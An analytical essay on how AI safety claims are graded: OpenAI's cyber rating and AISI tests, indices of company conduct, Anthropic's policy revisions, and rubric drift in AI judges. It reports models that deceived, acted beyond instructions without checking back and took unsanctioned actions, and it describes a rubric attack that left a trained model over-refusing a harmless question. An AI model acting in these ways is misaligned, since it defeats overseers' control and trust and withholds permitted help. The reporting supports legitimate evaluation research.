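A developer can also give itself an unfavorable assessment. While its Astra model was still in preparation, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

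In December, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), an outside test using a cyber range, which is a simulated network that a model tries to break into. The range had stronger security than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure their capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

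According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news account of the test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with a twelfth cut short by an infrastructure fault. Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78 percent on this network. The institute concluded that its results supported the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had by then given both GPT-6.2 models in its November system card. It thought the results showed the second of the two abilities in particular.

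However, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials but effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The test is therefore weaker evidence about the start of an attack, which OpenAI's definition includes. The network also had no security team watching it and was smaller than most companies' networks. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. It described its result as a lower bound on the models' abilities. Because OpenAI's criterion concerns what a model can do at its best, more tests could strengthen the case for the rating but could hardly show that the models fall below it.

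Agreement on a strict rating is more persuasive than agreement on a lenient one, because a developer who wants to release a model usually has a reason to rate it as less dangerous. The developer also has some incentive to rate it as more dangerous, since a "Critical" rating advertises the model to the approved security professionals who can get a more permissive version of GPT-6.2. But the institute had no such product to sell, and it ran its own test.

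OpenAI gave up more when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, but scrapped the launch after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain also said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

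OpenAI withheld the model despite having promoted it as state of the art in several fields, so self-assessment can evidently produce a verdict that hurts the company. But outsiders can't check that verdict, because they can't test the model. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. When the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the public could not tell whether the new model had met the same standard by a wide margin or whether the standard had changed.

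Comparing a model with its predecessor is also uninformative if the predecessor was a poor baseline. On the day OpenAI confirmed it was shelving GPT-6.1, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, already on the market, took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Promises to the White House

Companies also grade their own conduct. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen of them signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text, and checked each one against what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

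The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple, which had signed a year later than the first companies, came last with 13 percent. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

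A zero meant only that Wang and colleagues had found no sufficient public documentation, so the scores don't show that the companies kept about half their promises. Just one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the others in private. For security in particular, a company may have good reasons not to publish the details.

Some companies had publicly described how they were meeting the commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them. Meta said it had fulfilled the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting and wanted evidence that Meta had also shared information it had not made public. Salesforce cited a programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI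 systems, so Wang and colleagues did not award it the point.

In both cases the disagreement is partly about what the promise meant. The White House had set out all eight commitments in three pages, without saying what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues had to supply the criteria, and they refined these while scoring. Two of them scored every company on every indicator separately, and their first scores matched in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6 percent. They call this substantial agreement, but two people who each gave a point about 53 percent of the time would agree on about half the cases by luck. Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for this, comes to

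κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is only moderate for indicators designed to be easy to decide. The whole team discussed the disputed cases and agreed on final scores.

A larger problem is that a promise that didn't really fit a company could still raise or lower its score. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them was 92 percent, but half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images and mostly received full marks by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent. Leaving out the four indicators for this promise would lower the overall average from 53 to about 47 percent. In contrast, companies that largely don't develop models could receive a zero for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

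Model-weight security was the worst category under either of the two averages the paper gives for it, 17 percent in the abstract and 23 percent in the results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has a zero on this commitment in the introduction and full marks in the final table. Readers can trace the error because Wang and colleagues published all 480 scores, each with a reason and references. Anyone who disagrees with their treatment of Salesforce or the image-marking commitment can recalculate the result.

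### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct with a less transparent method. For the summer 2026 edition, staff at the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains such as risk assessment and existential safety. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain results.

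Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+ (2.66, where 3.0 is a B). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) received Cs, and Meta received a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers criticised several companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause development.

One reviewer can change a company's letter grade. Anthropic missed a B−, which requires 2.7, by 0.04, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Each reviewer accounts for a seventh of the overall score on average, so if one had graded a notch higher throughout (about 0.33 points), both companies' scores would have risen by about 0.05, enough to lift each to the next grade. One stricter reviewer could therefore explain OpenAI's apparent decline from a C+ in the previous edition, and the panel had gained a new member since then. The gap of more than two points between Anthropic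 and Mistral is much too large to explain this way.

Reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The risk-assessment domain contains three indicators on a company's internal testing and three on outside checks. If a company tests its own models thoroughly but allows no outside checks, one reviewer might reasonably give it a B and another a D, depending on which half they weighted more. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between this discretion and consistency, but it keeps individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell whether a C came from a panel that agreed or from one split between As and Fs, and they can't calculate an agreement rate like the one Wang and colleagues reported.

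The institute is independent of the companies in ISO/IEC's terms, because none of them controls it. But it campaigns for stricter rules, and poor grades support its case, so its impartiality is open to question. Companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. They get credit on another for answering the institute's own survey. These are 2 of 10 indicators in one of six domains, so they would make up only about 3 percent of the overall score if indicators and domains were weighted equally. The institute chose the graders but did not give the grades itself. The graders include well-known academics and the president of Encode, an organisation that advocates for regulating AI.

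I think bias is more likely in the general level of the grades than in the ranking, because a campaigner has an interest in showing that the whole industry is failing.

The index also rewards disclosure, which is not the same as safety. The institute can't verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, and they took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may give reviewers more to credit. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, and the published grades don't show how much of the drop was due to not responding.

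Four companies appear in both this index and the White House study. Both rank Google third and Meta fourth, and they differ only on whether OpenAI or Anthropic comes first. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both rely mostly on what companies publish, so a company that documents its work well would do well in both.

### Social impacts that developers leave out

A developer can avoid contradiction by making no claim. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied reporting on seven social impacts of AI models, including bias, privacy, environmental effects and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. The other 20 came from developers who had tested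 both their own models and other companies'.

The researchers scored the reporting on each impact from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation and its context). First-party reporting averaged 0.77 and third-party reporting 2.64. The paper's quarterly averages give about 0.56 for the 186 release reports alone, so the 0.77 presumably includes developers' later publications.

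The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. Reuel and colleagues included release reports whether or not they mentioned social impacts, but searched for third-party evaluations of those specific impacts. A developer that covered two of the seven impacts as thoroughly as the average outsider, and ignored the other five, would average 0.75 across all seven. Much of the gap could come from the impacts developers skip. A lack of detail probably contributes too, since few first-party reports reached the top score in any category. The scores also measure how fully an evaluation was reported, so a bad test described in detail can still score well.

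Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by testing a model for bias, but they can't work out from its answers how much its developer paid content moderators or how much electricity was used to train it. Only 8 percent of the release reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and third parties hardly covered it either. Reporting on environmental impact has declined since 2023, which suggests that developers could report more than they do. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often go ahead only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or are legally required.

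### Which claims reach an outsider

Companies largely choose which safety claims outsiders can examine, and this can make self-assessment look more reliable than it is. Suppose 60 percent of their safety claims are well supported, and companies submit half of those for review but only a tenth of the rest. Out of every 100 claims, reviewers will see 30 that are well supported and 4 that are not. Even if reviewers make no mistakes, they will find that 88 percent of the claims they see hold up.

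This kind of selection could easily occur in the real cases. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February report but not its two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review, a right that METR wants to remove from future arrangements. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared. The UK institute has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it plans to test other companies' models.

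If companies tend to submit their stronger arguments for review, METR's criticism of the February report is more worrying than a single case normally would be. But the reviewed claims could also be weaker than average, because outside evaluators have limited time and may choose the most powerful models or the most doubtful claims. With so few published reviews, nobody can estimate how often developers' safety claims are wrong.

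Selection also distorts comparisons between companies. Outsiders know about the flaws in Anthropic's survey because Anthropic described it publicly and let METR see the questions. A company that relied on a worse survey and showed it to no one would avoid this criticism.

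## What happens when an organisation revises the criteria it is graded on?

Between February and July 2026, Anthropic twice reworded the threshold at which it would consider AI research automated. The safety argument that METR had reviewed was about this threshold. Anthropic's verdicts from before and after the changes are therefore hard to compare.

Criteria for AI need frequent revision. When Anthropic wrote the first edition of its policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs, and they now run code and use computers by themselves. But a developer that grades itself has a stake in the new criteria, and it can change them just when the old ones become inconvenient.

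### How a rubric drifts

Criteria drift most visibly when an organisation rewrites them. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for comprehensive tests after six months' worth of improvements to a model, up from three in the previous edition. A model described as "tested on schedule" could therefore have met either requirement, depending on which edition was in force.

Graders can also start to read a rubric more leniently without anyone editing it. Anthropic (2026) describes a borderline case in its log of policy changes. In 2024 it replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, although one could read the policy as requiring a formal amendment first. Anthropic thought the new tests were stronger, and they may well have been. But a company that interprets its own rules will face many such choices and has a reason to prefer the easier reading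 each time.

Sometimes the grader changes, as when the AI Safety Index added a member to its panel. Many evaluators now use language models as judges to grade other models' answers, and replacing one judge with another can affect grades as much as rewriting the criteria. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) gave three AI judges the same rubric and asked which of two answers was less harmful. On one set of comparisons, Qwen3-14B agreed with the human labels 82.6 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V3 73.1 percent.

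Finally, an organisation may drop the criteria that are hardest to score, which can raise its result, just as removing faulty tasks from a benchmark can. If a system scores 16 out of 20 on each of four criteria and 6 out of 20 on a fifth, dropping the fifth raises its overall score from 70 to 80 percent, even if there was a good reason to drop it.

### Five checks on a revision

Standards bodies in other fields have formal procedures for revising a text. For a developer's own policy, five simpler checks help separate a justified revision from drift: whether the developer gave notice, whether it recorded what changed, who made the decision, when the new text took effect, and whether anyone re-scored the old results.

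Advance notice gives outsiders a chance to object before the change is final. A record of the changes saves them from comparing the two versions line by line. Who approves the revision matters most when the approvers would have failed under the old criteria. An effective date shows which version applies to a given model. Old and new results are comparable only after re-scoring. None of these five checks establishes that the new criteria are better.

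### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety framework is the easiest to check because the company has documented its history in detail. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them within a 134-day period in 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. The rules in that version, published as the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cover four of the five checks.

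| Check | Rule in version 3.4 | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect | Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect |
| Record | Log the differences; keep the current version online | Past versions are online too |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same company writes, approves and applies the text |
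| Effective date | Publication is tied to it | Every version has one |
| Re-scoring | No rule | New risk reports cover all models in public use, under the current text |

The record of changes is good, but thinnest for the largest ones. In May 2026 the website had marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, which changed the most. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might not have helped much, however. The summaries can't replace the text. According to the website, version 3.1 did not significantly change the policy's substance, but according to the changelog inside the document, the new wording of the research threshold involved "some substantive changes".

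The October 2024 revision shows why it matters who decides on changes to the criteria. Anthropic had reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in the new edition it doubled the interval between tests. Its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the required sixfold safety margin between current models and dangerous ones, and it replaced that figure with a more general requirement. Anthropic explained that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but when a company misses a requirement and then relaxes it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the requirement was bad or just inconvenient. They can at least ask that about this revision, because Anthropic published the shortfalls itself.

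A smaller edit came in May 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy amended a footnote so that ASL-3, a set of security requirements, no longer included protecting a model against sophisticated insiders. Previously the policy had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into force for the first time that month. It argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model, so few insiders were worth defending against. Even if that is right, meeting ASL-3 required slightly less after the edit than before.

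### The pause commitment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that in the first edition Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

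Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, split the policy in two. One part sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The other recommends what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay development in certain situations, for example if it had a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, and no strong argument that the risk was contained.

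Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the revision in its announcement. Its tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped, and some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a RAND report that described the report's highest security level as "currently not possible".

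Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. Critics can reply that the pledge was most valuable in exactly that situation, since a promise to pause is easy to keep when everyone else has paused. GovAI worried that other developers would weaken their own policies in response, and that the new version relies heavily on what Anthropic reports about itself. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index similarly criticised several companies for changing the standards they had set for themselves.

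The disagreement depends partly on whether a pause by one company would lower the total risk, which can't be determined from the policy's text. Whatever the answer, the old pledge let outsiders identify a breach, which would have occurred if Anthropic had trained a model past a threshold without the required safeguards. Under the new policy, the company has to publish its reasoning about the risk, and critics can dispute that reasoning but can't show that Anthropic broke a rule.

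Anthropic had left the requirements for its higher safety levels largely undefined, so it could have kept the pledge and filled them in with safeguards that were easy to meet. It acknowledged this option but rejected it, saying it would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Weakening the requirements this way would have been worse than openly withdrawing the pledge, and much harder for readers to notice.

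The timing of the rewrite is awkward. On 10 February, two weeks earlier, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds in version 2.2, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Under that version, crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Version 3.4 has no such threshold and instead requires regular reports on that risk.

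Anthropic has since held models back, though no rule required it to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) still calls pausing AI development itself infeasible and undesirable, but he argues for slowing down and hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. Until then, Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, and outsiders will have no published criterion for judging whether it did so too early.

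### A threshold that keeps changing

In version 3.0, the threshold for automated research referred to AI that fits two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or merely doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 chose the first meaning, which is much more demanding. In the example from version 3.4, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" scale grows 9-fold. At double the rate, a year would bring two years' growth:

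9 × 9 = 81-fold

Twice as productive a research staff would not necessarily achieve that, since the staff is only one of the inputs.

Version 3.4 then dealt with a case that earlier versions had left unclear, in which progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI assistance, but AI tools keep it at 9-fold. AI has doubled the rate, because a 9-fold gain equals two successive 3-fold gains, but the overall rate is the same as before. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady rate gives some reason to expect that rate to continue. Models can also cross the threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

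That may be a sensible definition, but Anthropic made it while judging its own models against the threshold, which also affects when it must obtain an external review. Unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, Anthropic must obtain a review only when a risk report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold and the public version of the report omits important information. A narrower threshold therefore also narrows the requirement for external review. METR's reviews so far have not depended on that requirement.

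Not every revision has favoured management. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including the new wording of the research threshold, which helps readers who see only the latest verdict.

Anthropic handles its safety goals in much the same way. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals the company has completed or substantially modified. In February, Anthropic set a goal that by January 2027 it would be at least as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It declared success in October. Anthropic graded itself, but anyone can confirm that it did not rewrite the goal to match the result.

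Publishing numbered versions of a policy lets outsiders see changes, but it doesn't prevent them. Anthropic's board could have approved all of these edits under the policy's own rules, and no outsider had a veto.

### Rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI can in effect change its *Preparedness Framework* without issuing a new version. When it introduced version 2, dated 15 April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions for doing so: it would confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

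The promise of a public acknowledgement partly meets the need for notice and a record, but OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold. The third condition is especially hard for an outsider to check, because a company can argue that its own release adds little risk once a competitor's dangerous system is available. If several developers adopted such a clause, one careless release could lead each of them to relax in turn, although the fourth condition should limit how much they relax. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and a response from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

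Anthropic's current commitments also depend on competitors, but in a different way. Some of its promises to delay apply only if it is clearly ahead or if all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments. Under both companies' policies, the same version can require different things in different months, so a complete claim would have to specify the version and which of its conditions applied.

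Version 2 also removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI's framework tracks. According to Fortune, tests for whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy went from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet the specific definition of severe harm that the framework requires. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. In version 1, the "Critical" level for persuasion had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. He accepted that society would have to deal with much of the problem, but did not think this excused OpenAI.

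Persuasion is hard to grade because the same ability can do good. Fortune mentions research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Anthropic left persuasion out of version 2.2 on the grounds that nobody understood it well enough yet. Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The September revision added harmful manipulation to the capabilities the company tracks, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The risks covered by a claim that a model "passed the developer's safety framework" therefore depend on the developer and the year.

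OpenAI began revising the framework again in 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite was under way while Astra was close to a critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring and security, and Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. The timing of the revision doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI was trying to loosen the rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model "Critical" and linked to the company's 2025 announcement of the framework. To compare that rating with a later one, readers will need to know whether both used the same edition.

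### Rubrics for AI judges

Small changes to an AI judge's grading rubric can have large effects that nobody notices. An evaluator who edits the rubric will usually check the new version on a benchmark, a set of cases that humans have already labelled. If the judge agrees with the humans as often as before, the evaluator accepts the edit. Ding and colleagues showed that a judge can pass this check and still become much less accurate on other material. They call this rubric-induced preference drift.

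The study used human judgements from five public datasets to build four pairs of test sets. Each pair had a benchmark, on which the editor had to preserve the judge's accuracy, and a target, on which the evaluator would use the judge without checking it. The editor could change only the wording of the rubric and could see only a small sample of each set.

The attack used an automated search. In each of several rounds, the program collected the benchmark cases that the judge had got wrong and the target cases that it had got right. It labelled all of them as mistakes and asked another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to improve the rubric. DeepSeek-V3 was not told that the judge had got the target cases right. The program then discarded rubrics that did badly on the benchmark and kept those that did worst on the target. The final rubric had to do at least as well as the original on a separate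 benchmark sample.

For Qwen3-14B, the judge used in the search, accuracy on the four targets was:

| Target | Original rubric (%) | Edited without feedback (%) | Found by the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Real | 61.9 | 57.2 | 52.4 |
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Creative | 59.1 | 56.2 | 54.5 |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF-RMB | 82.6 | 80.2 | 54.7 |
| Harmlessness, Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 69.8 | 67.7 | 62.7 |

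The largest loss was 27.9 percentage points, which left the judge only slightly better than a coin toss. Its accuracy on the corresponding benchmark rose from 68.6 to 70.6 percent, so the edit would have looked like an improvement on the usual check. Changing the judge would not have exposed the problem, because Gemma-3-27B lost 21.7 points with the same rubric and DeepSeek-V3 lost 18.8. Reading the rubric might not have helped either, since a separate language model preferred it to the original in all 30 comparisons.

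The damage can spread to another model if a developer trains it on the judge's verdicts. One edited rubric favoured refusals and very short answers as the safest choice. A model trained on the resulting verdicts refused to answer a harmless question about which physical characteristics people find attractive in a partner, while the comparison model answered it.

But the 27.9-point loss is the worst result of a deliberate attack, so it is a poor guide to how much damage honest editors do. The edits made without feedback are a better one. Across the three judges and four targets, they lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on average and by 5 at most, and they raised it in three of the twelve cases. Two other refinement methods in the experiment also sometimes caused large losses, but they too received the reversed feedback, so they don't represent ordinary editing.

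The attack also depends on nobody checking the judge on target cases. With 100 human-labelled target cases, a fall from 82.6 to 54.7 percent would be easy to detect because it is more than four times the standard error, but a fall of 1.3 points would be undetectable. Labelling some cases from the setting where the evaluator will use the judge would therefore catch sabotage but could miss slow drift.

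*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that honest attempts to improve a rubric can also make grading less accurate. It compared five ways of having a language model score open-ended answers, on four sets of answers already scored by experts. The simplest method, which gives the model a single rubric, did best. It reduced the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. If those points are shares of the scale's range, 25 points is one step on a scale from 1 to 5.

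Methods that used AI to refine the rubric or optimise the prompt did worse, often because they added noise or overfitted the artificial examples used for tuning. Splitting the rubric into many small criteria did not help either. Dev and colleagues compared methods rather than successive editions of one rubric, so their results don't measure drift. The results do suggest that evaluators should be wary of elaborate rewrites that look good on a small validation set. Dev and colleagues recommend checking an AI grader against experts in the relevant field before using it.

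### Separating the rubric from the system

An evaluator who has changed a rubric can still compare old and new results by regrading an old system. Suppose system A scored 70 under rubric 1, and a later system, B, scores 78 under rubric 2. The evaluator takes A's stored answers, grades them under rubric 2 and gets 75. The 8-point difference then splits into two parts:

78 − 70 = (75 − 70) + (78 − 75) = 5 + 3

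The new rubric accounts for 5 points and the better system for 3. System A is an anchor because its answers stay the same while the rubric changes.

If the judge has also changed, one more regrade isolates its effect. Suppose the new judge gives A's answers 72 under the old rubric and 75 under the new one. Then the judge contributed 2 points, the rubric 3 and the system 3.

The split is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. If B scores 73 under rubric 1, it is 3 points better than A under both rubrics. But if B scores 71, it is 1 point better by the old criteria and 3 points better by the new ones, because rubric 2 rewards something B does particularly well. Neither figure is more correct, so the evaluator should report both. With several anchors, the evaluator could see whether this happens often. If three old systems gain 1, 5 and 9 points, the average shift is still 5, but subtracting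 5 from every new score would be unfair to some systems.

If A's and B's scores under rubric 2 each have an independent standard error of 2 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a 3-point improvement could easily be due to chance. The estimate of the rubric's 5-point effect is usually more precise because both gradings use the same answers.

Regrading was expensive when people had to do it. Dev and colleagues found that their best AI graders cost less than a thousandth as much as non-expert human graders and were about as accurate in a small pilot. An evaluator could therefore afford to regrade years of answers, provided it has kept them and the old rubric.

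Safety frameworks usually produce verdicts rather than scores, but a developer could still judge one model under both the old and the new text whenever it moves a threshold. If the verdicts differed, readers would know that the revision changed the outcome. Because Anthropic has kept version 2.2 online, an outsider with enough access to its newest models could also judge them against the old entry-level-researcher threshold, even though the current policy no longer requires Anthropic to do so.

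## How do other engineering fields revise a standard without losing comparability?

Anthropic's board can approve a new version of the company's safety policy without any outsider's agreement, and it can take effect the day it is published. A company that makes boilers or encryption software may have engineers on the committee that writes its standard, but those engineers have to persuade the other members to change it, and the old edition stays on record under its own date.

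### From proposal to withdrawal

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, follow a typical procedure, set out in the 21st edition of their *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026). National standards bodies such as ANSI do the voting. Those that take an active part in a committee are called its "P-members".

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start a new standard | 12-week ballot by default |
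| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | Until the group agrees |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the committee looks for consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for comments |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment on the revised draft | 12-week ballot |
| Approval | They vote on a final draft, with no further technical changes | 6-week ballot |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and issues the text | 6 weeks |

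A committee revising an existing standard can skip the proposal ballot. If it uses all the other stages, comments and ballots take at least 26 weeks (8 + 12 + 6), plus time to write drafts and answer objections. It can save time by skipping the committee draft, or by publishing straight after the enquiry vote if the text passes and needs no technical changes. ISO and IEC cancel most projects that haven't reached the approval stage after 36 months, though they can grant one extension of up to a year.

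The public can usually comment at the enquiry stage, when many national bodies post the draft publicly. The committee has to respond to every comment from the national bodies, and its secretariat must send them a report that reproduces each comment with its observations. A company that revises its own policy can ignore criticism without anyone learning that it received any.

A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose only P-members vote, 21 for and 9 against. The draft has 70 percent support but fails because 30 percent of the votes are negative. A vote against counts only if it comes with technical reasons. If two of the nine objectors give no reasons, 7 of the remaining 28 votes are negative. That is exactly a quarter, so the draft passes.

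Each edition of an ISO/IEC standard has its publication year in its name, as in ISO/IEC 19790:2012. It also has a "stability date", until which users can expect the text to stay the same. For a first edition, this date is at most five years after publication. The committee then confirms, revises or withdraws the standard, and each confirmation can last up to 12 years. The committee may start a revision early, so the stability date is not guaranteed.

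ISO and IEC limit how a committee can change a standard between editions. The committee can issue a correction only for an accidental error or ambiguity that could lead people to apply the standard wrongly or unsafely, never to update outdated material. The corrected text lists the changes in its foreword. A testing laboratory that can't tell what a requirement means can ask for a clarification, which the committee posts online and which must not add or change any requirement. Changes of substance need an amendment, which goes through the same stages as a full revision. After two amendments, the next change of substance requires a new edition.

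Withdrawing the old edition takes another committee decision, and people can still use it afterward. Regulators and certification bodies decide how long to keep accepting it, and they usually accept both editions during a transition period.

This procedure covers four of the five checks on a revision: notice, a record of changes, a decision by people other than the company under assessment, and a date. It does not cover the fifth, re-scoring, because it doesn't require anyone to test old products against the new edition.

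### Dated and undated references

Standards often refer to other standards, and the form of the reference determines which edition applies when the other standard is revised. *Directives, Part 2*, the ISO/IEC (2021) drafting rules, distinguishes dated from undated references. With a dated reference, such as ISO/IEC 19790:2012, "only the edition cited applies". An undated reference, such as ISO/IEC 19790, means the latest edition with any amendments.

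Undated references keep requirements current without further work, but they let a requirement change while the document that contains it stays the same. Dated references prevent this but can tie people to an obsolete text. To reduce that risk, an older form of the rule, in the C programming language standard's clause on *Normative references*, encouraged the parties to an agreement to consider using newer editions.

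A rule about future products can reasonably cite a standard with or without its edition. A certificate should always name the edition, because it records a test against a particular text on a particular day. "Complies with ISO/IEC 19790" could be true when the laboratory signs it and false a year later if the standard is revised, even though the product hasn't changed.

Even careful institutions sometimes fail to tie a standard to a fixed edition of the documents it cites. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles keys. Its text, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), takes its technical requirements from ISO/IEC 19790:2012. The reference names the 2012 edition, but NIST added that the latest edition applies. ISO/IEC published the third edition, *Information security, cybersecurity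 and privacy protection* (2025), in February 2025. Read literally, FIPS 140-3 changed its requirements that month, even though NIST had not edited it.

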